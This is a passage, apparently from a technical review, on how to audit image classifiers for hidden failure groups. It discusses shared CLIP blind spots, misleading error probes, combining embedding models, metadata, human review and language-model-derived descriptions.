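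Bias can also lead an auditor to misname a group that the method did find. In the *CB-SLICE* tests, for example, Bias-to-Text returned "native" for a group of women on whom the classifier failed.

These findings show how bias could distort an audit, but they don't measure how often it does. The disability study also doesn't address race or gender.

### Classifiers built on the same embedding model

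Many developers now build classifiers by training a small model on frozen CLIP embeddings. If the auditor also uses CLIP, the audit and the classifier have the same blind spots. Suppose CLIP gives the same embedding to a harmless lesion and a cancerous one. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The audit can't separate them by embedding either, so it can't reveal what caused the error.

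An error probe can be actively misleading here. Suppose a linear classifier predicts "positive" when

$$v \cdot z + a > 0$$

Among truly positive examples, the classifier is right exactly when this condition holds. An error probe fitted to those examples can therefore reach perfect balanced accuracy by using the same weights $v$ and constant $a$. Its failure direction is $-v$, which points towards what the classifier labels negative. The probe has only reproduced the classifier, though the auditor may think they have found a strong and simple failure.

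There seem to be no direct tests of this situation. The closest evidence comes from audits that used the classifier's own activations. In these, Jain and colleagues' probe mostly reproduced the classifier's confidence, and Domino scored nearly 15 points lower than it did with CLIP. That gap may overstate the problem for a classifier built on CLIP, since CLIP's embeddings contain much more than one task requires. But the audit would still lack any distinctions that CLIP leaves out, so the auditor should use an embedding model that was trained differently, such as DINO.

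### Adding other sources of information

A second search helps most when it misses different failures from the first. If two methods each find 36% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss a given failure 41% of the time. A 50% chance that a failure exists would then fall to 39% after one search finds nothing, and to 29% after both find nothing. Methods that use the same embedding will often miss the same failures, so the second search will add less.

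**Several embedding models.** Bissoto and colleagues recommend combining models in future work because CLIP and BiomedCLIP produced different kinds of groups in the cardiomegaly audit. They didn't test how many more real failures this would reveal. *Eyes Wide Shut?* provides indirect evidence that combining models can help. Adding DINOv2 features to CLIP's improved a chatbot's answers about visual details in images, but too large a share of DINOv2 features made the chatbot worse at following instructions.

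An auditor can also reuse that paper's search to look for blind spots in their own data. They would list pairs of images that have very similar CLIP embeddings but dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings, then keep the pairs where the classifier is right on one image and wrong on the other. If many of these pairs differ in the same way, such as the direction an animal faces, the auditor can label that attribute and test it directly. A test set of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs, so the search is practical for most test sets.

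A vision-language model may not be an independent check, because many contain a CLIP encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same visual patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better, but an auditor should find out which encoder a model uses before relying on it to describe images.

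Metadata can reveal a distinction that the embedding leaves out. Liu and colleagues' framework, for example, supplements the images with reports and metadata. The main obstacle is that metadata is often missing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, in which fewer than 4% reported race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported age groups.

Even rich metadata can fail to explain a group. In the cardiomegaly audit, A4 and A14 had the same description, "support devices, unknown", but sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that groups discovered from embeddings may mean little to a doctor. It proposes CAPRA, a method that ties each group to attributes people can interpret.

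**Human review.** People can notice things that the embedding ignores. In the dog example, no cluster stands out, but 90% of the misclassified dogs face left, so someone looking through the errors would have a good chance of spotting the pattern. The SpotCheck paper also examines two-dimensional maps of several well-known datasets, where some failures documented in earlier research appear as small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering method would probably not return. This was an informal case study, and the paper notes that nobody has systematically compared such maps with automatic clustering.

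General knowledge about a task can also complement patterns in the data. GH-ESD gets some of its descriptions from a language model's knowledge of what makes a task difficult and others from the images. Its precision-at-10 was 0.62 with only the language model's descriptions, 0.21 with only those from the images, and 0.73 with both. Only 14% of the patterns from the two sources overlapped.

None of these steps can reveal a failure on inputs that the test set doesn't contain. *FailureAtlas* (2025) criticises existing methods for relying on fixed test sets, which may have few examples of some kinds of input, and instead looks for failures in image generators by exploring new prompts. The equivalent for an image classifier is to collect or generate pictures of situations that the test set lacks. Eyuboglu and colleagues also advise auditors to keep running standard evaluations on representative,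 accurately labelled data, because a search that finds no failures could otherwise give them a false sense of security.
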